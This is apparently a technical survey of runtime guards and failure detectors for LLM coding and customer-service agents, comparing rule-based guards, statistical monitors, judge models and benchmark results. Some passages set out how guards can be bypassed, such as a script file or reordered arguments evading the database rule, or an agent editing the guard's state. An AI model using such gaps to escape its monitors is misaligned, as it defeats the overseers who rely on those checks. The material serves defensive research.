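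In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues showed that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties too. One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action while the program runs as if each one had taken effect, then releases them all once the audit has happened. If the audit never happens, the actions are never released. With a coding agent, the agent would work on a copy of the repository, and the guard would merge its changes only after the tests had run. This keeps untested changes out of the original repository, though it doesn't make the agent run the tests.

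If a program's runs always end, as agent runs do, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that an empty run satisfies and that software can evaluate on the run so far. To do this, the monitor must be able to withhold actions, but the agent needs real results to continue. It can't get a reply to an email that the monitor is withholding, and the model can't choose a refund amount until `get_order` has returned the prices. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if the monitor must pass each permitted action through before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. A working copy of the files or database avoids this limit because the copy supplies the results. For payments and messages, the engineer is mostly limited to safety properties and has to find the step to forbid.

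### The five-part rule

Agarwal and Jain write each guard as a tuple P = (E, G, A, R, S). The table shows the parts, using their server rule as an example. Their agents often wrote a working server, tested it and finished, and the server then shut down with the agent's command-line session.

| Part | Function | Server rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, eligibility | Reads the task description once and decides whether the rule applies | The task asks for a server or similar program that stays reachable |
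| G, runtime predicate | Decides at each event, from the commands so far and from S, whether to act | The agent tries to stop after launching a server that it has not both detached from its session and then tested |
| A, action | Adds an instruction or denies a tool call | Instruct the agent to relaunch the server in a new session and test it with a separate, later command |
| R, release condition | Ends the intervention | The agent has detached and tested the server, or has already had one reminder |
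| S, state | Stores facts about the run | When the agent launched, detached and tested the server |

S and G serve roughly the same purpose as Schneider's monitor, which stores a state and rejects some steps in each state. E limits the rule to certain tasks. A and R are needed because the guard does something other than halt the agent. AgentSpec and Agent-C are two languages for writing similar runtime rules.

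Keeping E apart from G separates which tasks a rule covers from when it acts. A rule that covers too many tasks uses extra tokens and distracts agents that were doing well, and one that acts too late can't prevent an irreversible step. An early version of the server rule treated any Python or Node script as a server launch, and the check it ran when the agent stopped fired in 82 of 178 trials. The next version required both an explicit request for a lasting service and a recognisable launch command.

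The server rule reminds the agent only once, so it doesn't enforce anything in Schneider's sense. If the agent ignores the reminder and tries to stop again, the harness lets it. The rule set for the middle tier of GPT-5.6 has eight families, six of which include a rule that acts when the agent tries to stop. One such rule tells the agent to search the log of its final LaTeX run for a warning that the task forbids. Only two families deny commands, the one for damaged databases and one that protects a website after the agent has deployed and tested it.

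### How failures become a frozen set of rules

A failure can be turned into a rule only if it meets the three conditions described earlier: the agent can do the task, the failure has a visible warning state, and the guard doesn't have to supply the solution. Agarwal and Jain look for such failures by running the agent twice on each task without a guard. If the agent passes one run and fails the other, they read the failed run. If it fails both, they use the failure only if the trajectory shows that the agent skipped a specific procedural step.

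They then cluster the failures by mechanism rather than by task, so a key-value store and a package server that both stopped when the agent's session ended would be in the same cluster. For each cluster, they write down a chain before testing the rule: the risky state, the intervention, the behaviour that should follow and the condition that the verifier tests. The chain lets them tell a rule that never fired from one that fired but had no effect on the agent.

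Agarwal and Jain then screen each rule by trying it on tasks that need it and on similar tasks that don't. One rule about exact text replacement applied to a chess task because the task's description contained a phrase meaning "one per line", so they narrowed the rule. They retired others, including broad rules about repetition, scope and depth of verification, because runs in which these fired tended to break. The problem with the repetition rules fits Jha and colleagues' finding that repeated steps were almost as common in one model's successful runs as in its failed ones.

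A rule enters the final set only if it has an observable failure state, has fired in a successful test and applies to an acceptable selection of tasks. Agarwal and Jain then freeze the set and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each source file to reveal any later change. For the middle tier, they evaluated 13 configurations before settling on 11 rules. The cheapest tier shares five of the source files, while the most expensive has five broader families of rules that act when the agent stops. These differences suggest that engineers may need to repeat at least part of the work when the model changes, though nobody recorded how many hours the work took.

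Agarwal and Jain derived the rules from the same benchmark tasks they later used to test them. They say that no source file contains task names, paths of test files or expected answers, but some of the patterns still look fitted to particular tasks. The rule that protects a deployed website matches the file name `hello.html` and the path `/git/server`, and a rule about rebuilding a program matches `mystery.c`. Anyone adopting these rules elsewhere would probably have to rewrite such patterns and screen them again.

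### A worked conversion: the damaged database

SQLite is a small database program that keeps its data in an ordinary file. It can write recent changes to a second file, the write-ahead log, before merging them into the main one. For a database called `main.db`, the log is `main.db-wal`. If the main file is damaged, the log may contain the only good record of the latest changes, but opening the database can cause SQLite to merge the log and delete it. In one run without a guard, an agent opened the only copy of a damaged database before copying the log, which altered the evidence it was supposed to recover.

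This failure meets the three conditions. Unguarded agents succeeded at such recoveries in other attempts. The risky state is visible in the commands, since the agent is about to open the database and has not yet made a copy. Insisting on a copy also gives away nothing about how to recover the data. The rule is a safety property, ¬open W copy, and its five parts are:

- **E:** the task description contains a word such as "corrupt", "damaged", "recover" or "lost". If it also mentions a database, the guard applies a stricter test of what counts as a copy.
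- **S:** the guard stores whether this is a recovery task, whether it involves a database and whether a sufficient copy exists.
- **G:** the proposed command matches a list of commands that can change the data, and the guard has not recorded a sufficient copy.
- **A:** the guard denies the command and tells the agent to copy the file together with its companion files and work on the copy.
- **R:** the denials end when the guard records a sufficient copy. There is no limit on their number.

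Suppose the task is "The database main.db is corrupt. Recover the orders." A run might go like this:

1. The agent proposes `sqlite3 main.db .dump`, which would open the original. The guard denies it.
2. The agent runs `cp main.db backup.db`. The guard allows this, but doesn't count it as sufficient because the log is missing.
3. The agent tries to open `main.db` again, and the guard denies it again.
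4. The agent runs `cp main.db* /evidence/`, which copies every file whose name starts with `main.db`. The guard records a sufficient copy.
5. The agent opens `/evidence/main.db` and starts the recovery.

Step 3 is why the rule has no limit on denials. If the rule could deny only once, an incomplete copy would be followed by the loss it is meant to prevent.

The published code also lets readers work out where the rule would go wrong. Take the task "Three customers lost their loyalty points. Look up their balances in the database shop.db." Nothing is damaged, but the word "lost" makes the rule apply, so the guard blocks an ordinary query until the agent has copied the database. This false block adds a step or two. A worse one could occur if the agent copied a whole folder with `cp -a /data/shop /backup`. The guard seems to recognise a complete database copy only if the command mentions the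 directory `/app` or names the companion files in certain ways. The agent would then stay blocked, despite having copied the database correctly, until it happened to write the command differently.

The rule also misses some cases. An early version overlooked databases opened from Python. The frozen version catches Python code typed directly into the command, but if the agent saves the code as `recover.py` and runs `python3 recover.py`, the guard allows it because the command contains no reference to SQLite. The guard also allows `sqlite3 -header main.db`, because the pattern only matches a file name immediately after the program name. The guard records the copy when the agent proposes it and has no hook that runs after a tool call, so a copy that fails because the disk is full still unlocks the original.

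Schneider described this difficulty for a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending. An agent with a command line can open a file in a huge number of ways. A sturdier guard could make the original files read-only until a verified copy exists, so that the operating system blocks changes from every program, instead of checking individual commands. The agent must not have permission to undo this or to edit the guard's record of the run, because a program that can alter the guard's state can also get around it.

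### Starting from a catalogue

Agarwal and Jain write rules for failures they have seen. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead compiled 36 types of exception from a review of 55 papers. They grouped the types by where they arise, using 12 parts of the agent and its surroundings, including the goal, the memory, the tools and other agents. In their design, a classifier assigns a type to each exception and a registry supplies a matching response.

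Each response, or handling pattern, specifies what to do about the failed operation, whether to continue the run, and how to repair the agent's state. If a tool is unavailable, for instance, the software might pause and try again. If the response fails, the software escalates to a person, another agent or a backup program. Zhou and colleagues list 48 combinations and match some of the exception types to them. An engineer can use one pattern for several types. For example, returning to an earlier state suits both corrupted memory and bad tool output.

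The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but each entry must be turned into a rule before software can enforce it. The right-hand column below is an assessment of what ordinary software could test.

| Exception type | Handling suggested in the catalogue | What software could test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable tool | Retry with growing pauses, or switch to another service | An error code or a timeout |
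| Malformed output | Check the output against a fixed format | Whether the text fits the format |
| Stopping too early | Define completion criteria and test them before ending | Only criteria that somebody has written for the task |
| Tool output that is wrong but well formed | Test plausibility, or compare with an independent source | Only values for which another source exists |

Further down the table, the catalogue leaves more for the engineer to work out. Many of the 36 types also raise no exception in the programming sense. One reviewed paper describes a broken calculator that returns wrong sums without an error message, so a classifier triggered by errors would never run.

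Zhou and colleagues tested the design in a single case, with AutoPR, an agent that proposes code changes on GitHub. They asked it to add a made-up user as a reviewer and to note in the project's README that a review had been requested. They worded the request to lead the agent into a forbidden plan, and the agent tried to change a protected workflow file. GitHub rejected the upload. Repeating the upload could not help, so the next step was to trace the file name in the error message back to the agent's plan. A new prompt then ruled out changes to workflow files, and the agent produced a different plan, which GitHub accepted.

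This shows that a late error can be traced to an early decision, but it's weak evidence that the software works. Zhou and colleagues simulated the logging component by analysing the logs by hand, and simulated the recovery with the new prompt. None of the 36 types covered a missing permission, so they filed the error under mismatched protocols, which was a loose fit. They count the second run as a success, although the agent only mentioned the non-existent user in the proposal and in a new text file, and wrote in the README that a review had been requested. A guard like the one against announcing failed refunds could reasonably have flagged that statement.

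### Failures that resist conversion

"Never refund the wrong amount" has the form of a safety property, but a guard can enforce it only if software can work out that an amount is wrong. In the bookshop, software can work out that €55 is wrong because the task names the atlas and `get_order` returned its price. But if the customer paid €38 after a discount that appears nowhere in the run, no check on the trajectory could detect that a €40 refund is wrong. One limit of monitors that Ligatti and colleagues list is that a rule may depend on a value the monitor doesn't have.

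Engineers can sometimes write a narrower rule that catches some of the failures in a category. One paper in the SHIELDA review describes a search tool that returned articles from 2024 when the agent had requested 2020. A guard can compare the years because both appear in the run. The guard would have to redo the sums to catch the broken calculator, and the harness would need access to the payment record to check the discount.

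Failures caused by missing knowledge are even harder to turn into rules. Agarwal and Jain classed failures in large-scale editing, video processing and query optimisation as gaps in capability and wrote no rules for them. An instruction containing the missing algorithm might work, but it would supply the solution, which their third condition rules out. AdaMAST, which sorts failures by where they would be repaired, would probably class these as missing domain knowledge rather than as problems with the harness.

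They also wrote no rules for several tasks where they found no reliable point to intervene, including checking the legality of chess moves, fitting spectra and designing primers (short pieces of DNA used in laboratory work). In some of these tasks, the error may arise in the model's reasoning and become visible only in the finished answer. Categories such as "overlooked context" or "reasoning-action mismatch" are also hard to turn into rules, because a guard has to interpret what the model wrote. The guard can pass the text to a second model, but then the rule is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

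Other requirements concern several runs, such as giving two customers with the same complaint the same answer, and no monitor of a single run can enforce them. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning whether an outsider could infer a secret from a program's behaviour. This depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. An engineer can substitute a stricter rule about single runs, such as forbidding all messages after the program has read a confidential file. In the bookshop, that rule would block every email to a customer once the agent had looked up the order.

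## Detecting a failure while the run is still going

A guard can only act on a failure that software recognises before the run ends. When engineers can't write a test for a failure, they can use a statistical monitor that flags unusual runs or a second language model that reads the run and judges it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a single-author paper, compared all three methods. Most of its 2,823 recorded runs come from small models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B), with some from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey planted many of the failures, for example by corrupting the data that a tool returned, to know exactly when they began.

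Two rates matter for any detector. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of failed runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags.

### Checks on totals, calls and tool results

Dubey's agents had to call tools and report a total. Three checks, written as ordinary code, test the run without access to the correct answer:

- The total check recomputes the stated total from the results that the tools returned.
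- The coverage check confirms that the agent made every call the task requires.
- The contract check compares each tool result with the shapes that the tool can return, such as a list of prices.

The first two run when the agent gives its answer, and the third runs as soon as a result arrives. The table compares the total and coverage checks with the statistical monitor.

| Runs | Failures caught by total check | With coverage check added | Good runs flagged by checks | Failures caught by monitor | Good runs flagged by monitor |
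| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| 120 later runs, checks frozen | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | not reported | not reported |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the first row, so the last row is the fairer test, and detection rates there were only slightly lower. The checks flagged none of the 64 good runs, but a check that wrongly flags 4.5% of good runs would still do that about one time in twenty. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures, but there were only ten good runs to test for false alarms.

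Much of the success depends on the coverage check, which needs someone to list the required calls. Listing them is easy when every task has the same form and much harder when the request is to fix a bug. The tasks also had a total to recompute. The results are therefore good evidence for checks on work whose correctness is easy to state, but provide little evidence about other work.

The bookshop run would probably pass. The €55 refund is the sum of two prices that `get_order` returned, and the agent did call `refund`, although the payment failed. Dubey's separate check for invented figures has the same gap, because it accepts any amount that can be calculated from the tool results.

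The contract check had the lowest false-alarm rate, with none in 1,825 healthy runs. It flagged 46% of the runs with corrupted context and 44% of those with loops, nearly always within one step of the start of the failure. It caught none of the other planted failure types, and a wrong price in the right format passes it. An even simpler check, about five lines of code, tests whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call. It caught all seven runs in which an agent had given up without saying so, with no false alarms in that set of 30 runs.

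### A monitor fitted to healthy runs

Dubey's monitor needs no description of any failure. It learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them:

1. **Describe the step.** The software turns each step into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 represent the text, four represent how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and seven describe the action, including the tool, the time taken and any error.
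2. **Predict the next step.** A small recurrent network (a network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward) predicts the next set of numbers. Its internal connections are random and never change. Dubey fits only the final layer, on healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.
3. **Measure surprise.** The software compares the prediction with what happened and divides the error by its usual size in healthy runs.
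4. **Accumulate surprise.** A running score adds up small departures that would not be alarming on their own.
5. **Raise an alarm.** The score crosses a threshold set on healthy runs.

The fourth step uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method from 1954 for inspecting production lines:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the standardised surprise at step *t*, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score falls when a step's surprise is below the allowance, but never drops below zero. Suppose κ is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and five steps have surprises of 0.9, 0.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2. The score is then 0.4, 0.1, 0.7, 1.5 and 2.2, so it passes the threshold and triggers an alarm at the fifth step, although no single surprise exceeded 1.3.

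To set the threshold, Dubey runs the monitor on healthy runs that were not used to fit it and records the highest score in each. If false alarms are allowed in 5% of healthy runs, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these peaks exceed. The software scores the text, the uncertainty and the action separately and uses the highest score, so that averaging doesn't hide a change in one of them. Keeping the scores separate seems to matter more than the choice of network, since a conventional recurrent network did better than Dubey's when it had the same three scores.

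The monitor takes time to accumulate evidence of a failure. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that scores each step by its distance from a typical healthy one. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler detector's when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points higher when at least nine remained.

Detection also varied by type of failure. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught 48–100% of loops and 17–100% of cascading tool errors, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. An agent that works normally with bad data takes few unusual steps. Adding measurements of the content, such as how well a result matches the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% across ten sets.

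A more serious limitation is that the monitor depends on the model it was fitted to. Dubey measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor fitted to Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.527 on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools, and raised false alarms on 75% of good runs. After Dubey refitted it to healthy Llama runs, it scored 0.885. Fitting is quick, but it requires new healthy runs whenever the model changes, and probably after some harness updates too, since Dubey found that the tools and even the temperature have to match.

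Naturally occurring failures were harder to detect than planted ones. In 30 runs at temperature 0.9, there were 11 such failures, three of them with invented counts. The monitor caught one of those three and ranked the 11 failures no higher than the good runs. In another set of runs at the same temperature, it still flagged 36% of good runs after refitting. These samples are tiny, but they give reason to doubt that detection rates for planted failures will hold in daily use.

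In its favour, the monitor is very cheap. Preparing the measurements and scoring them takes less than a millisecond per step.

### Learning from runs that failed

A monitor can also learn from runs labelled only as passed or failed. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one on runs from four benchmarks, with 62,227 recorded runs by 39 models in all. For each step, the software extracts the action, the tool, its arguments and the result, and turns the words into numerical weights. A small network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network then estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon.

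Each step's label depends on the run's final outcome. With a horizon of three, the last four steps of a failed run count as warnings, and all earlier steps and all steps of successful runs count as safe. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run counts as a warning. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate successful runs, aiming for 10% false alarms.

The table gives results for τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and WebArena, which simulates websites. The last column is the average share of a failed run that remained when the alarm sounded, with missed failures counted as zero.

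| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Share of run remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| | Unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| | Unlimited | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |

A high detection rate is of little use if the alarms come near the end of the run. One older method for finding anomalies in logs flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but with only 4–8% of the run remaining. That might be early enough to hold back a final report, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files would usually have done so by then.

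Averaged over all horizons, PrefixGuard flagged from 56.1% of failed runs on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. But every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs. Words in the record can reveal the task, so the network may partly have learned which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues also did not test new agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes another detector trained on outcomes, with a setting that trades accuracy for earlier alarms. The paper warns that a change of agent or subject may require refitting.

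Huang and colleagues also checked 359 retail runs against five written rules, such as cancelling an order only while it is pending. They found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 successful ones. In five of those 21 successful runs, the tools did not reject the forbidden action. Stopping such a run is a false alarm by the benchmark verifier's standard, but a shop might well want it stopped. So the number of false alarms depends on whether the verifier tests everything that matters.

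### A second model as judge

A language model can judge whether an action makes sense, which is hard to capture in a rule or a surprise score. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 161 prompts drawn from recorded runs. It detected 54.8% of failures, with 5.2% false alarms. These prompts were a different set from the one used to compare the checks with the monitor, so the similar detection rates don't mean the methods are equally good.

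The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. In the same set of runs, the monitor caught every case with corrupted context. This suggests using both, with the lightweight monitor triggering calls to the judge. Dubey first simulated this with a hypothetical judge that caught 90% of failures and had a 2% false-alarm rate. The combination kept 82% of the detections of a judge called at every step, with 8% of the calls. With the rates measured for Gemini, it kept only 43% of the detections.

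Calling a judge at every step gives it many chances to be wrong. If each call has a 5.2% chance of a false alarm and the calls are independent, a good run of ten steps has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.948¹⁰). Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but in *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose judges called at every step raised false alarms on a large share of good runs.

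Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model to detect failures during a run. At each step, it receives the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. They also built AFTraj-2K, a collection of 2,272 runs covering programming, mathematics and questions that need web searches. About half the runs succeeded. The rest failed, either because the researchers planted an error or because the agents made one on their own. For the agents' own errors, other language models marked the decisive step.

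They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in two stages. The first used pairs of partial runs that differed by one step. The model was trained to answer "continue" for the shorter run, which ended just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm for the longer one, which included it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent. The table compares the trained model with general-purpose models on 332 test runs.

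| Judge | Good runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with the exact step named | Seconds per call | Price per 1,000 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% | 1.0 | none (runs locally) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% | 25.8 | $2.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 47.2% | 10.6 | $0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.9% | 38.0% | 12.1 | $0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% | 1.3 | $1.83 |
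| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 3.6 | $3.69 |

The cost is minor, but the delay is significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would add about five minutes to an average run of 11.5 turns if the agent waited for each verdict. A local model also needs hardware. AgentForesight-7B took about one second per call on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor.

Zhang and colleagues' main score, Exact-F1, combines how often the model named the exact step across all failed runs with how often it did so across the failed runs it flagged. AgentForesight-7B scored 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6. The lead was much smaller on web tasks (48.7 against 41.8), where most failures occurred naturally, than on programming tasks (78.9 against 49.3), where all failures were planted. The training data contained the same kinds of planted errors, so the overall score probably overstates the advantage on natural failures.

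The 2.4% false-alarm rate (4 of 169 good runs) may also be too low, because Zhang and colleagues had removed every successful run that contained a tool error or a step that didn't fit its purpose. Real agents often make a mistake and recover. Three of the four false alarms came from such recoveries, in which an agent checking a calculation first reported a wrong answer and then corrected itself.

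On Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentForesight-7B identified the exact step where the error occurred in 57.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 38.1%. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, so they seem to cover only the runs that each model flagged. If so, the two models located about the same number of errors, and AgentForesight-7B scored higher because it flagged fewer runs.

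Dubey also tried the statistical monitor on AFTraj-2K. Its AUROC was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, so a detector can rank runs fairly well and still have no threshold at which its alarms are useful. In 61% of the failed runs, at most three steps remained after the error, too few for the score to build up.

### How many good runs each alarm costs

In Dubey's tests of the checks, about half of the runs failed. An agent in daily use should fail less often, so false alarms would matter more because there would be more good runs to interrupt.

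Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 100 would fail. A detector that catches 54% of failures finds 54 of them. The monitor at temperature 0.2 and the total check on later runs both have this rate, and the judge's is close. The table varies only the false-alarm rate. Its last column assumes that one interruption in five ruins a run that would have succeeded.

| False-alarm rate | Good runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted per failure caught | Share of alarms that are false | Good runs ruined |
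| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 0.8 | 45% | 9 |
| 17% | 153 | 2.8 | 74% | 31 |

At a false-alarm rate of 17%, the guard has to repair 31 of the 54 failures it catches to make up for the runs it ruins, compared with nine at 5%. If a better agent failed in only 2% of runs, a detector with the 17% rate that caught the same share of failures would interrupt about 15 good runs for every failure it caught. The 5% row is also a cautious reading of the checks, since there were too few good runs to rule out a rate close to that.

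The one-in-five figure is invented, and these detection results aren't enough to calculate the real one. They show whether an alarm goes off in the right runs, but not what the agent does after it is interrupted. Some detected failures may be impossible to repair, and an unnecessary warning may not ruin a good run. Huang and colleagues call for controlled experiments on the effects of interruptions, and Dubey ran a separate trial of repairs.

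Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the condition for a net gain. If *p* is the share of runs that would fail without the guard, *r* the share of those that it rescues and *d* the share of good runs that it ruins, then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

and the guard helps only if p > d / (r + d). At a 10% failure rate, it has to rescue failing runs at more than nine times the rate at which it ruins good ones.

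Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer trained a small model to predict failure and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. They then tested two responses to its alarms: undoing the agent's last action and adding a warning. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered the success rate of the agent model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. An accurate detector therefore isn't enough to justify a guard, and the effect of acting on the same alarms can differ greatly between models.

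## Benchmark comparisons of agents with and without guards

Researchers can test whether a guard helps by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Six recent studies do this or something close to it, but some count forbidden actions and others count completed tasks. A guard can stop every forbidden action without helping the agent complete more tasks.

### Rules against forbidden actions

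Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing guards. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), predicates (conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what the software then does). This one is for a simulated household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

When the robot is about to pour something, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the target isn't listed, the run ends. Other enforcements ask the user for permission, have the model re-examine its plan, or carry out a set action such as slowing a car. For the bookshop, an engineer could combine the trigger `refund`, a predicate `exceeds_item_price` and a request for permission. Someone would still have to write `exceeds_item_price` as a Python function,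 and the rule's reliability would depend on that function.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules in three domains:

- **Code.** They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run Python in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% appears to leave out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw. The reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.
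- **Household robot.** Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none. Its success on safe instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Driving.** With six rules, a simulated self-driving car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

The hand-written rules came from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, and the driving rules from the project that supplied the scenarios. The perfect scores therefore show that the language can express these rules, but provide little evidence about hazards nobody has described. The household tasks also resemble one another, since the pouring rule alone stops 96 of the 250 hazardous ones. The tests included no ordinary coding tasks, so it's unknown how often the code rules would interrupt normal work.

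A fairer test used rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1. For code and household tasks, the researchers gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were really hazardous, but the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped. It's therefore unclear whether the rules missed 29% of the hazards, as the recall implies, or less than 5%.

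Some of o1's rules were too broad and others too narrow. One banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant, and another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. In the driving test, where o1 had no example scenarios, its rules prevented five of the eight violations. One rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

### Rules about the order of actions

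Many policies say that one step must come before another, for example that a shop assistant has to identify a customer before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce policies of this kind while the model is still writing a tool call:

1. The model starts to write a call, such as `get_order_details`.
2. The software adds the proposed call to the record of the run and looks up any facts the rule needs, such as who owns the order.
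3. It translates the rule into a logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.
4. If the call would break the rule, the software discards it and has the model write another, with a penalty that makes the rejected version less likely.
5. This continues until the model produces a permitted call or reaches the limit on attempts.

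With an open model, the software can check a half-written call and replace a single argument. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities needed for this, so those models have to rewrite the whole call.

The lookup in step 2 lets a rule use facts that are not in the trajectory. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. The shop only allowed refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but attempted the refund anyway. Agent-C compared the requested method with the one on record and blocked the refund, and Claude passed the case to a person.

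The main tests used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The last column below counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Guard | Conformance to the rules | Tasks completed within the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | None | 83.7% | 66.1% |
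| | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

The rules encode the same policy that governs the test tasks. This overlap is less of a problem than it would be with rules written from observed failures, because a real shop also knows its policy in advance.

### Why conformance is not task success

Agent-C should achieve a perfect conformance score by design, since it discards every call that fails the check. But a perfect score doesn't mean that the customer got what they needed. An agent that never opens an order can't break a rule about opening orders. In the bookshop, a €55 refund to the original card obeys the payment rule even though it is €15 too much. With Agent-C, both closed models conformed fully, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed to complete about 25% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 29%.

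A guard can improve conformance while making the agent complete fewer tasks. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges the agent's output against a written policy. It raised the open models' average conformance from 37.79% to 73.8%. But one of those models, Qwen3-32B, completed 9.57% of the retail tasks with DynaGuard, 25.52% without a guard, and 53.31% with Agent-C.

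A task counts as completed only if the agent also follows the rules. An unguarded agent that gives the right refund without identifying the customer fails the task, but it would succeed if a guard made it check the customer's identity first. Some of Agent-C's gain may therefore come from tasks in which the agent already reached the right result but broke a rule. That improvement is still useful, but it's different from solving tasks that the agent couldn't solve before.

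The formula may also differ from the written policy. The refund rule printed in the paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", while the policy requires an existing gift card. Unless another rule or the payment tool checks that the card exists, a refund to a made-up gift card would count as conforming.

### Guards that send a tool call back

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tried to prevent ordinary mistakes as well as forbidden actions. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, with simulated tool replies. In 182 of these, they changed a reply to cause trouble, for example by leaving out data or adding a malicious instruction.

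They classified incorrect runs by what went wrong with the tool calls. The table gives the distribution for two of the six models.

| Failure | Example | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing call | Creating an event without checking for conflicts | 57.2% | 38.8% |
| Repeated call | Making the same unsuitable call again | 21.2% | 29.5% |
| Wrong tool | Looking for free slots when the task needs a conflict check | 13.1% | 23.6% |
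| Invalid or missing argument | Writing a date in the wrong format | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking that this is allowed | 0.7% | 3.3% |

They then wrote three guards, which run together before each tool step. One checks the arguments, one looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or redundant calls. The guards either pass the call or return feedback, which prompts the agent to revise its plan. If the problem remains after two revisions, the software blocks the call and alerts a person. The paper describes the guards as rule-based, but each is a prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

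The guards raised every model's overall score, by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the system prompt changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points. GPT-5.2 Pro's small gain from the guards may be related to its many missing calls. The guards run only when the agent proposes a call, so an agent that skips the last call and answers directly would not trigger them.

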